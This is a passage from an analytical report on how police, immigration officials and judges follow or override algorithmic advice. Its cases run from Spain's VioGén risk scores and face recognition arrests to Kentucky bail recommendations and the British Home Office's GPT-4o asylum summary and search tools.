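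Officers can raise the level VioGén computes but cannot lower it, and they rarely raise it. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which the Spanish organisation Eticas carried out without access to the program or its data, cites a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona for its figure that officers kept the computed level in 95% of cases. Ten years after that study, officials gave The New York Times roughly the same figure, according to the newspaper's investigation, reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). It is unclear whether anyone had counted again. The 2014 study does not cover the forms police have used since, because the ministry's researchers only collected the cases for the fourth version in late 2015.

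Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of *officers* left the score unchanged, which is different from saying that officers kept 95% of scores. Keeping 95% of scores could mean that each officer raises one in twenty, or that a few raise many and most never raise any. The second pattern would be more worrying, but the published figure is consistent with both.

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The program rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death. Neighbours told reporters that the police had never interviewed them, and a police report noted that Hemid was tired during questioning and wanted to get home. The officer who accepted the score had therefore also supplied the information behind it, and anyone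 who doubted the score would have needed evidence that nobody had collected.

The Star reports that 55 of 98 women whose killings a judicial agency reviewed had been rated at negligible or low risk. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes an earlier leak, which showed that 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their aggressor had such ratings. According to Eticas, however, these two levels held 94% of active cases in 2015 and 87% in 2021. The small group with higher ratings accounted for 44% of the 98 killings, so the program did identify women in greater danger, although it rated more than half of those killed as negligible or low risk. The comparison is rough because ratings change during follow-up. The ministry also objects that some killings took place more than a year after the first assessment or were committed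 by a different partner.

Predicting any new attack is easier than predicting a killing. A 2017 study by the system's developers, cited by AlgorithmWatch, found an "area under the curve" between 0.658 and 0.8. This means that, given one woman whose partner attacks again and one whose partner does not, the program scores the first woman higher about 66% to 80% of the time. This is clearly better than guessing, but according to the ministry, 14% of women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible risk have reported further harm.

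What counts as "low" risk also depends on how many police there are. The developers of the fourth version wanted few dangerous cases rated "low" and most serious ones rated "medium" or above, but they also fitted the share of cases at each level to the resources available for protection. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, the developers' book, acknowledges that such choices lead to over- and underestimates of risk. It calls a high rate of wrong "low" ratings unacceptable, whereas false alarms do less harm because many of the measures protect the woman without restricting the man.

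In September 2020, Spain's National High Court ruled against the ministry because the Guardia Civil, a national police force, had poorly protected a woman who reported her husband. According to del Pozo Pérez (2023), the program had rated the risk as low, and the officers lowered this to "not appreciated", the lowest level, without making further enquiries. The Star describes what seems to be the same case, in which Stefany González Escarraman's husband killed her near Seville in 2016, but says the program itself produced the lowest rating. If del Pozo Pérez is right, the officers departed from the system's advice and made things worse, yet anyone counting overrides would have treated this as independent judgment. The judge who refused Escarraman a restraining order also cited the score as evidence.

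The new rules took effect on 30 June 2025 and abolished the "not appreciated" level, partly because some women with that rating had later suffered serious attacks. Officers still decide whether they agree with the result, but they can still only raise it, and can do so for signs that the form does not cover. The form does cover threats with a knife, so an officer who thinks the program gives such a threat too little weight has no obvious ground for raising the level. Madrid's regional government has since asked for a review of the new version, pointing out that three of the last four women killed in the region had a low rating. Four deaths are too few to show whether the new version is better or worse than the old one.

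### Why officers agree with a score

Officers who made up their own minds would often have chosen the same level as the system, because nearly nine in ten cases fall into two adjoining categories. The 95% figure therefore does not prove deference, although Eticas concludes from it that officers delegate their decisions to the system.

The rules also inflate the agreement figure. An officer who thinks a score is too high cannot lower it, so her disagreement counts as agreement. She can raise a score she thinks is too low, but this obliges the police to provide more protection at once. In some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women, according to a police union quoted in The Star, so raising one woman's score leaves less time for the others. The officer can also influence the score earlier by ticking "yes" instead of "don't know" on a doubtful item. If she then accepts the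 higher score, the records would show perfect agreement even though she had influenced the result.

Officers seldom raise the algorithm's scores, which suggests that trust in the program or the shortage of staff influences them more than fear of blame. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on the system, told The New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility", which would give officers a reason to leave scores alone. But an officer who fears being blamed for a death could protect herself better by raising the score, because nobody will accuse her of underestimating the danger. However, managers may criticise officers for using up resources if they raise scores.

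Eticas repeats a claim by Estévez Mendoza (2020) that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload. This fits the experiments on mental load, but Eticas gives no figures to support the claim.

Even the agreement rate is unknown for VeriPol, another Spanish system, which analysed the wording of reports to the police to detect false ones. Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol, its star AI* (2025) says the outlet asked the ministry which stations used the program, how many reports it processed and how often it flagged one as false. The ministry replied that the police had stopped using it on 21 October 2024 and refused to provide the data.

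### Face recognition on the street and in investigations

Live face recognition is easier to study because an identity check usually settles whether the alert was right. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray (2019) observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials in London for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. They could analyse 42 alerts. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, but four disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people officers stopped, the system had correctly identified eight and misidentified 14.

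The officers rejected more than a third of the alerts, so they were not simply rubber-stamping them, but they were still wrong in almost two-thirds of their stops. Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to act on an alert unless they saw a reason not to. This is close to the shift in criterion that laboratory volunteers showed when they saw the label "same person". It may also have been a deliberate choice, because a stop takes the police a few minutes and missing a wanted person may have much worse consequences. The passer-by might weigh these differently. Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whom officers let go, so how many of those rejections were correct is unknown.

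The software has since become much more accurate. The Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) note that the force reviewed its false alerts and found it had arrested only people on wanted lists, but add that recent events have put such reassurances in question. The greater accuracy has a drawback for officers, who had good reason to doubt every alert in 2018 but may now work for months without seeing a false one. In February 2024, the system falsely flagged Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to prevent knife crime, near London Bridge. He says officers kept demanding his fingerprints after he had shown them several identity documents. If his account is right, this was automation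 bias, though a single incident cannot show how officers usually behave.

American detectives have arrested people based on a facial recognition search of a still photograph. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The software had matched a blurry frame from the shop's camera to his old driving-licence photograph. The search report included a warning that the result was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. A detective then showed a set of photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams. The police arrested him without establishing where he was at the time of the theft, and held him for about 30 hours.

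The software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone who compared his photograph with the same video was likely to see the resemblance too. The contractor's choice was therefore not independent confirmation, though it appeared to be. Detroit accepted this point in a 2024 settlement with Williams, which bars its police from arresting anyone on the basis of a face-recognition result alone or a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

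Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 for shoplifting and hitting a police car, and he spent ten days in jail although he had been about 30 miles away at the time. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking. The victim had identified her from a photograph about eight years old, and nobody had asked him whether the woman he saw was pregnant. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

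These cases all came to light because the arrest was wrong. They show which checks detectives skipped, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. When the match is right, skipping the same checks leads to a conviction and attracts little notice. Adensamer and Klausner attribute such errors partly to too much trust in biometric evidence, and cite research in which DNA evidence made a conviction significantly more likely in cases that were otherwise weak. Detectives may also have skipped checks before they had the software. Comparing these arrests with ones that began in other ways, such as with an anonymous tip, would help to show whether the software makes a difference.

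### Crime forecasts in the Dutch police

Ethnographers can see what official records leave out because they spend months or years watching people work. For *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022), Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva followed the introduction of crime forecasts in the Dutch police for 31 months. The program divided the map into small squares and predicted where crimes such as burglary were most likely. Intelligence officers had to pass these predictions on to police managers.

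At first the intelligence officers just delivered the output. Managers wanted to know why a square was risky, but the program could not show this, so the intelligence officers began to add their own interpretations. Later they chose which predictions to pass on, and eventually they replaced the predictions with their own judgment, which managers followed in the belief that it came from an algorithm.

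An agreement rate would be misleading here too, but in the opposite direction from Spain. A patrol that drives to the recommended street appears to follow the algorithm, although someone earlier in the process may have already overruled it. Managers found the intelligence officers' reasons more useful than a coloured square, though the officers were not necessarily better forecasters than the program. In the experiment with Dutch street officers, by contrast, a one-sentence explanation made no significant difference. One possible reason is that managers could question an intelligence officer, whereas the explanations in the experiment were fixed.

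How far officers can use their own judgment also depends on the organisation. Albert Meijer, Lukas Lorenz and Martijn Wessels compared predictive policing in Amsterdam and Berlin in *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations* (2021). In Amsterdam, officers treated the system's output like a colleague's opinion, which they could weigh against others. In Berlin, the system worked more like a cage, leaving less scope for professional judgment. Officers' psychology is unlikely to differ much between the two cities, so the difference probably comes from how each force set up the work.

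Officers' opinions of a system are a poor guide to how they use it. Jorgensen and colleagues cite interviews with 40 Police Scotland practitioners in which officers were averse to predictive risk assessment and face recognition. At a workshop Jorgensen and colleagues held, where half of the 30 participants were police, every group that filled in a form on risk assessment of individuals judged the risk unacceptable. The Spanish police were also sceptical of VioGén when it was introduced, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times, but it soon became part of the daily routine.

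### Sorting visa applicants and detaining migrants

From 2015 to 2020, the British Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red before an official read them, with nationality as one of the criteria. Officials examined red applications more closely and were more likely to refuse them. In 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that litigates over technology, challenged the tool in court. They argued that it discriminated and reinforced its own ratings, because officials refused more people from a country with a bad rating and those refusals then justified the rating. The Home Office withdrew the tool that August, before a judge could rule.

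A higher refusal rate for red files does not prove that the colour influenced officials, because red files would have been weaker if the tool worked as intended. But the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration had warned that the rating could in practice become the decision. An official who expects a problem in a red file reads it differently, and almost any file contains something to object to, such as an unexplained bank deposit. To find out how much the colour mattered, the Home Office would have had to hide it from some officials or compare applications just either side of the line between two colours.

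Canada hides the result of its sorting from some officers and shows it to others, but the two groups handle different kinds of application, so comparing them is not a fair test of how seeing the result affects officers. Canadian courts have not examined the question closely either. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a work permit applicant objected to the use of Chinook, the display that condenses files for officers. The Federal Court answered that an officer had made the decision and that it had to be judged on its reasonableness and fairness. That may be sound law, but it does not resolve how the software had shaped what the officer read.

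US immigration officials changed a risk assessment tool to suit their decisions. In 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationwide for people it detained who might face deportation. The program used factors such as criminal record and family ties to rate each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. It then recommended detention or release, or left the choice to a supervisor. Supervisors could override its recommendations. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed the program in 2017 so that it no longer recommended release for anyone.

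Figures from the lawsuit *Velesaca v. Decker* show that until mid-2017 the New York ICE office released about 47% of the people whom the program rated as low-risk, and afterwards about 3%. The change came from the agency's decision to detain more people, not from officers becoming more deferential. Once the program could no longer recommend release, detaining someone with a low rating no longer counted as overriding it. *Manipulating Risk* (2020), by Kate Evans and Robert Koulish, traces earlier adjustments in the same direction. An override rate for this system therefore reflects the agency's policy in a given year as much as its officers' behavior.

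### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Judges who set bail do work comparable to that of police and immigration officers. They decide quickly whether to lock someone up, and the public may blame them if a person they release commits a crime. Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. In June 2011, a new law added to the score a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, unless they had a reason not to.

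Kentucky's judges already had defendants' risk scores when the state introduced a lenient recommendation for low- and moderate-risk cases in June 2011. Predictions and recommendations usually arrive together, but here the economist Albright could separate their effects. Albright compared the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, which received no new recommendation. A second comparison used defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, who had almost identical scores but different recommendations. Albright also compared defendants on either side of that line before June 2011, to remove the effect of any other differences there.

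Albright used this design to test whether advice works only by improving predictions or also by protecting judges who follow it from blame. The recommendation contained no new information, so it should have changed nothing if advice only improves predictions. But judges became more lenient where the recommendation protected them from blame. This is good evidence that officials follow advice partly for protection, although it comes from judges and not from police or visa officers.

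The effect faded. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), but then, the researcher Megan Stevenson said, "judges were going back to their prior ways". Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that more than half of the gain had gone by 2016. The article adds that a change in the law had given judges more leeway to ignore the recommendations, so habit was probably not the only reason.

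Compliance had never been high. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* calculates that the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time. The share of these defendants released before trial, with or without money bail, rose from 63% to 67%. This is smaller than the 13-point change partly because some of the people whom judges now released without money bail would otherwise have paid and gone home. Kentucky later adopted a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, but the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2021) found that it had not reduced pretrial detention, in part because judges ignored it.

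After the 2011 law, judges also departed from the recommendation more often when the defendant was black, and moderate-risk black defendants were less likely to be released than white defendants with the same rating. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal, reports that this gap had not been visible before the law. A 2019 study quoted in Criminal Legal News attributes the gap to judges reading "moderate" as low risk when the defendant was white.

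This looks like selective adherence, but there are two other possible explanations. "Moderate" covers a range of scores, and black and white defendants may not have been spread evenly across it. Also, if judges in mostly white counties followed the recommendation more often than judges elsewhere, there would be a statewide gap even if each judge treated similar defendants alike. Judges do differ in how often they follow recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% did so more than 70% of the time. Those who departed from the advice had a consistent view of their own about who was dangerous, often giving more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge.

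### How behaviour in service compares with the experiments

Officials in service, like the volunteers, follow computer advice selectively. Prior opinion matters in both settings. Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their own views on who should pay bail, and the Dutch intelligence officers replaced the program's output with their own judgment. Similarly, Dutch street officers in the experiment trusted advice less when it contradicted their experience. The evidence on prejudice is less consistent. Kentucky's records suggest that judges followed advice selectively in ways that disadvantaged black defendants, whereas the Dutch civil servants in the teacher experiment showed the opposite tendency.

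The clearest difference is how often people overrule a score. Most participants in the teacher experiments did so, while Spanish police leave about 95% of scores unchanged. The participants were given evidence that contradicted the score. A VioGén score is calculated from the officer's own answers, so evidence contradicts it mainly when the officer has learned something that the form does not ask about or that the formula gives too little weight. Finding such information takes an extra interview or a visit to the neighbours, and Hemid's neighbours say that nobody visited them.

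Researchers had also expected deference to grow as officials got used to a system. This may have happened in Spain, if the officials' account of early scepticism is accurate, but people in Kentucky and the Netherlands came to follow the advice less. What officials learn about their mistakes may explain part of this. A judge will hear about it if someone he releases commits a crime, but he never finds out that a man he kept in jail would have caused no trouble, so he learns to distrust advice to release, however good it is. A Spanish officer hears about the attack that follows a low rating but not about the one that a patrol prevented. This should make her more inclined to raise scores, but she rarely does. The obvious difference is that her own unit has to provide the extra protection, while the judge does not have to find the prisoner a cell.

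## British asylum caseworkers: pilot, rollout and inspection

In 2024 the British Home Office piloted two language-model tools with some of its asylum caseworkers, and it has since given both to all of them. Government inspectors surveyed the same workforce in the summer of 2025, when caseworkers had just received the first tool and the second was still in development. The evidence on these officials therefore comes from a trial, some data from live use and a survey of how they were coping, although nobody designed the three to be used together.

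### Two tools and their pilots

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses an asylum interview transcript into a short document, so that a caseworker returning to a claim can quickly remember what it is about. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers typed questions about a country, such as how its police treat opposition supporters, by finding and summarising passages in the Home Office's country notes. The Home Office tested each tool in two offices, which it chose because they were available rather than typical.

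| | Summary tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Users who answered the survey | 26, then 6 | 39 |
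| Users interviewed afterwards | 11 | 10 |

The figures for time saved come from the caseworkers' own logs. The Home Office calculated that the summary tool cut the time spent reviewing a transcript by 32%, which implies that caseworkers took about 49 minutes with it and 72 without. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while caseworkers wrote the decision. Both groups in the search pilot had a similar mix of nationalities and types of claim, so easier cases are unlikely to explain the difference. But the Home Office did not report assigning caseworkers to the groups at random, and people who like a new tool may remember it as faster than it was.

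The survey percentages are imprecise because few people responded. Of 26 users of the summary tool, about six (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. While 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. So few users replied after the second phase that the Home Office left their answers out. Among the search tool's users, 79% were confident that it represented the country notes accurately and 5% (two people) were not. A caseworker who doubts a summary has a reason to open the transcript, so low confidence is not necessarily a bad sign.

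Reviewers used Calibre, the Home Office's quality-checking system, to score a dip sample of decisions from each group and find out whether the tools had affected them. A similar share passed in both groups, and the reviewers attributed none of the failures to the summary tool. The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to have made decisions better or worse.

### Why the pilots could not settle over-reliance

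Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. This protected applicants, but it also removed most of the cases that could have revealed over-reliance, which can be seen only when a tool is wrong. Some errors may have got past the specialists, but the Home Office did not report using planted test cases, so it had no way of knowing how many of those errors the caseworkers caught.

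The samples were also too small to rule out a fair amount of damage to the quality of decisions. If about half of all decisions were satisfactory, the summary pilot would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points between the groups, provided that reviewers had scored every logged case. They scored only a sample, so the difference would have had to be larger. The pilot could have missed a tool that turned one decision in ten from satisfactory to unsatisfactory. The Home Office warned that the numbers were too small to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of applicants.

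It looked for over-reliance mainly by asking users about it. None of the caseworkers it interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision, or that it could have. They were probably sincere, but people are poor at noticing what influences their own judgment. Psychologists call one form of this the *bias blind spot*, the tendency to see bias in others more easily than in oneself. In the face-matching experiments, volunteers' judgments moved towards labels they had been told to ignore. Any caseworkers who skipped some of the reading may also have been reluctant to tell their employer.

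The time saving may be better evidence than the interviews. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, notes that the 23 minutes saved are time spent reading the transcript, and argues that the tool therefore saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This goes a little too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster without skipping anything. Users also still spent about 49 minutes on each review. But a caseworker who read the summary and then the whole transcript as carefully as before would save no time, so users must have read the transcripts either faster or less completely, and the pilot did not establish which.

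### From the pilots to every caseworker

In its evaluation, the Home Office recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools continuously in the early stages and evaluating them again on a larger scale. The search tool reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025. Alex Norris, the minister then responsible, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum*, that the summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026 (Norris, 2026). In another answer dated the same day, he wrote that the tool was not yet operational, perhaps because officials had drafted that answer earlier. He also promised in that answer that follow-up evaluations would come "in due course".

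Both tools run on GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that published a six-month investigation of them in October 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so its errors are a poor guide to how newer models would do the same job.

The most important change from the pilot is that specialists now check a sample of summaries after caseworkers have seen them, instead of checking every summary beforehand. Illingworth, citing freedom-of-information disclosures, reports that specialists had examined 203 summaries, of which 139 passed, 45 failed and 19 had no stated result. Summaries that fail or raise a query go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 reviewed there failed it. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the same initial failure rate, 22% of 203, and dates the checks to April–July 2026.

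The pilot and live use applied different standards to summaries, so comparing their failure rates does not show that the tool got worse. Open Rights Group concludes that the error rate has risen because 22% of summaries failed the first review in live use and 15% failed both reviews, compared with 9% removed during the pilot. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. In live use, a summary fails if the specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it a score of 2 or below for factual consistency. The new test is stricter in that an accurate summary can fail for not being useful, but it is more lenient about omissions. Specialists score whether a summary left out the most important facts, but according to Illingworth a bad score for this cannot by itself make a summary fail. A failure rate of about one in five is still high, especially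 for a check that gives omissions so little weight.

The group also calculates that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced in those months. This is based on Illingworth's estimate of 70,000 cases, from an average of 17,515 a month over four months. The estimate is probably too high, because the tool was in use for only about three of those months and the entire queue of undecided claims had fallen below 50,000 the previous November. If caseworkers received only 20,000 summaries, specialists would have checked 1% of them. A sample of 203 is large enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate (about 17% to 28%, if the specialists chose the summaries at random). The more serious problem with checking so few is that nearly every faulty summary reaches a caseworker, who has to notice the fault herself.

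One small indication of how often caseworkers do so is the dedicated inbox for reporting bad summaries, which received seven reports in four months. If a fifth of all summaries were unfit for use, caseworkers must have received thousands of them. They may not have noticed the problems, or they may have noticed them, relied on the transcript and not bothered to send an email. Illingworth rightly says that voluntary channels always under-report, and automation bias or ordinary busyness would each result in few reports.

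The search tool now gets even less scrutiny. In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it with the team that writes the country notes. By August, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, his successor Anna Turley had confirmed that this testing had stopped. The tool has no standard operating procedure, although Norris said caseworkers had received comprehensive training on it and all staff had to complete a general course, "AI for all", in 2025. The system logs every question caseworkers ask, so an auditor could see whether they check a claim once or go straight to writing, but nobody has published such an analysis.

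Ministers have answered most of the criticism by pointing to the caseworker's role. Norris told Parliament in June 2026 that "AI technology does not make decisions on Asylum applications" and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. Quality checkers also ask whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of a claim, but Turley confirmed that they do not assess the summary itself. A caseworker could also quote the transcript in the right places in a decision letter without having read the rest. The Home Office responded to criticism of the lack of an independent audit by saying that the tools were "still in early deployment and iteration". It said it was completing their entries in the government's public register of algorithms retrospectively. Turley also confirmed that the Home Office does not specifically tell applicants when it has used AI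 in considering their claim. Applicants are the people most likely to notice that a summary has left out an arrest or a threat, so not telling them removes a check that would take caseworkers little time.

Outsiders cannot easily fill the gaps in the pilot evaluation either. The Information Commissioner decided that the Home Office could withhold information about the evaluation under exemptions for policy-making and for information provided in confidence (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

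### Scoring a decision from 1 to 5

The pilots' finding on decision quality depends on the reliability of the scores used to measure it. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) explains how the Home Office calculates these scores and how often its main offices for adult claims reach each level. Inspectors working for John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, carried out the inspection from June to December 2025.

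| Score | Errors the checker finds | Share of decisions, November 2024 to October 2025 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| QS1 | Less than 20% minor errors | 39% | Satisfactory |
| QS2 | 20% or more minor errors | 15% | Satisfactory |
| QS3 | At least one significant error | 23% | Unsatisfactory, but outcome correct |
| QS4 | At least one "fail" error, outcome "probably correct" | 18% | Unsatisfactory, but outcome correct |
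| QS5 | At least one "fail" error, and either the outcome is "probably wrong" or the error concerns a matter such as safeguarding or security | 6% | Unsatisfactory and wrong |

A minor error would not affect the outcome. A significant error is a serious weakness or omission in the reasoning, and a "fail" error means that the outcome may not be reliable. For example, a hypothetical caseworker would make a minor error by misspelling the name of a village, a significant error by overlooking a medical report that supports part of the story, and a "fail" error by never asking about the arrest on which the whole claim depends.

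By this measure, 54% of decisions were satisfactory. The target was 75%, and none of the main offices met it. The Home Office put the figure for the same 12 months at 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. For 2023/24, the Home Office had published a figure of 52%, according to *A quick one from me on the stats*, a post in the newsletter Thoughts on Immigration. The inspectors calculated 45% for the main offices. In February 2026, Norris told Parliament that the next figures were late because the Home Office was reviewing its method and thresholds. Officials had told the inspectors about a plan to describe QS3 and QS4 decisions as "correct decisions with errors". On the inspectors' figures, the Home Office could then call 94% of decisions correct even if caseworkers decided cases exactly as before.

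The checkers' judgments are also unreliable. Senior caseworkers are supposed to review the technical specialists' work, but some offices had stopped doing this. Where reviews took place, only 38% of the specialists' assessments of decisions were satisfactory. In August and September 2025, a central casework team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 (79%) contained too little evidence and were therefore likely to be incorrect. In routine checks, only 6% of decisions are rated as wrong. The gap is very wide, although the figures are not directly comparable because the team looked only at grants and may not have chosen them at random.

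These problems further weaken the pilots' evidence, because reviewers used the same scoring system to compare decisions made with and without the tools, and inconsistent scoring can hide a real difference between two groups. It is also unclear from the scores how the rollout of the search tool affected decision quality. The share of decisions rated satisfactory rose from 51% in the year to March 2025 to 54% in the year to October, but the two periods overlap, all caseworkers had the tool only in the last few months, and the Home Office had started a separate quality improvement plan in March.

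### The caseworkers in the summer of 2025

The inspectors' survey closed on 7 August 2025, more than eight months before the summary tool became operational, so its findings on stress describe working conditions before that tool was introduced, not the tool's effect. The search tool had only just reached everyone by then, so it is also unlikely to explain much of those findings.

Of the 252 caseworkers who answered the question, 69.8% wanted to leave their job within a year, most of them as soon as possible. Their reasons included low morale, anxiety, exhaustion and poor mental health. When asked what senior managers prioritised, 83.7% said quantity, 2% said quality and 10.7% said both. About 86% disagreed that their targets were set at the right level. Senior managers told inspectors that quality and quantity mattered equally and that the targets were achievable. They tended to blame a lack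 of skills when staff missed targets.

Unhappy caseworkers may have been more likely to reply to the survey. Roughly one in eight caseworkers took part, based on a workforce of around 2,000 estimated from the number of leavers and the attrition rate. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after about 11 months in the role. A special retention payment had cut the rate from 45.5% to 26.2% in its first year, but the effect did not last. The Home Office replied that attrition was still lower than in 2021. It did not hold detailed exit interviews, so neither it nor the inspectors could say how many people left because of stress, pay or the content of the work. Recruiters had also not warned candidates clearly enough that they would read and hear traumatic testimony every day. Unlike the later studies of other officials, the survey did not use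 a clinical scale to measure burnout or trauma.

Such high turnover affects judgment as well as morale. In the survey, 73% said they often or always used the "interview-decide" model, in which the caseworker who interviews an applicant also decides the claim. That caseworker can compare a summary with their memory of the interview. If they resign before deciding, the colleague who inherits the file has only the text. New staff also have less experience to help them guess what a summary might have left out. If turnover has continued at the same rate, many of today's caseworkers have never decided a claim without the search tool, and soon many will never have decided one without the summaries either.

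The survey also found that use of AI was still patchy. Of the caseworkers, 56% had used no AI tool for interviews or decisions, 38% had used the search tool, and six people had used the summary tool, presumably in the pilot. Of those who gave an opinion on whether the tools made them more productive, 40% agreed and 28% disagreed, which is less encouraging than the 37 minutes measured in the search pilot. At least 27 people who said they had never used an AI tool must have given an opinion, so these figures don't reflect only the views of users.

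Another 15% of respondents, 38 people, had used other AI tools. The inspectors found evidence that caseworkers had inappropriately used tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters. The Home Office had given staff Copilot at about the same time as the search tool, but does not permit them to use it for asylum interviews or decisions. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. Unapproved use is harder to supervise than use of the official tools, because the Home Office's specialists do not sample the output and the decision letter may not show where a paragraph came from. Approved tools may soon help with letters too, as Norris (2025), in *Asylum*, told Parliament that an assistant for writing asylum letters was in development. Caseworkers who edit a finished draft may be less likely to notice that the reasons do not hold together than those who have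 to write them out.

Caseworkers relied on ready-made text even without AI. More than 80% of those surveyed found semi-scripted interview guides helpful, especially where their training had left gaps, and 44% had received no mentoring. Inspectors reviewing case files found signs that some interviewers using a script were not listening to the applicant. This resembles automation bias, although the aid was only a list of questions. It suggests that poorly prepared caseworkers depend on whatever help is available. If so, better training might also reduce over-reliance on the AI tools.

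### What happens to the saved minutes

In July 2025, the search tool reached every caseworker and the Home Office raised their productivity targets. Tuckett does not connect the two events, and a time-and-motion study later supported the new targets. But the timing illustrates why a tool that saves time does not necessarily reduce workload.

Suppose a claim takes a caseworker 12 hours and the two tools together save her one hour. Her manager could then raise her target by about 9% without lengthening her working hours, but a larger increase would give her more work than she had before the tools. Even a 9% increase would change her week, because the tools shorten reading and searching but not the interview. She would hear more accounts of torture or rape in the same number of hours, with less desk work in between. No study has measured whether this has happened to British caseworkers.

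How caseworkers cope with too little time is better documented. In 2023 the Home Office introduced a standard two-hour interview, and 77% of those surveyed disagreed that this was long enough for a thorough interview. Inspectors read transcripts in which caseworkers asked applicants to keep their answers short and did not explore important facts. An internal review team had found the same in 2024, with time pressure given as the reason. This evidence comes from asylum officials, not from volunteers or comparable workers, and it shows that some save time by finding out less. Whether they also read transcripts less thoroughly is unknown, but the summary tool makes that easier. The Home Office disputes part of the criticism, saying that since November 2024 interviews may last up to three hours where necessary and that the average was two hours and one minute.

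A hurried interview can also waste more time than a summary saves. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.7% of completed interviews required another interview, compared with 2.1% at the time of an earlier inspection, when there was no time limit. An extra two-hour interview takes as long as the summary tool saves on five claims. A summary also cannot make up for a poor interview, because it can contain only what the interviewer asked about and the applicant had time to say.

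The Home Office has decided fewer claims since it introduced the summary tool. Open Rights Group calculates that the monthly number of initial decisions from April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision was 29% longer. This does not prove that the tool slows caseworkers down, because the shrinking queue had left fewer claims to decide, and those left may have been harder. But nothing in the figures suggests that the minutes saved in the pilot have led to faster decisions.

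Tuckett's three recommendations were to end the "us and them" culture between managers and staff, to give quality the same weight as productivity, and to make sure the organisation learns from its mistakes. The Home Office accepted all three in full, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. If it carries out the second, managers will have to decide how much of any saved time caseworkers may spend on checking.

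## Trials of workload and exposure to distressing material in policing

Caseworkers in the British asylum pilots timed themselves, but the time police spend on reports can be measured more objectively, because a records system logs when an officer opens and submits each one. American researchers used these logs to test Draft One, a tool from the body-camera maker Axon that turns the audio of an incident into a draft report, with gaps for the officer to fill in. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Axon advertises the tool with a testimonial from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut their report-writing time by 82%. The broadcaster KQED reported that the same department averaged eight minutes with the tool and 23 without it, a cut of 65%.

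### The Manchester trial

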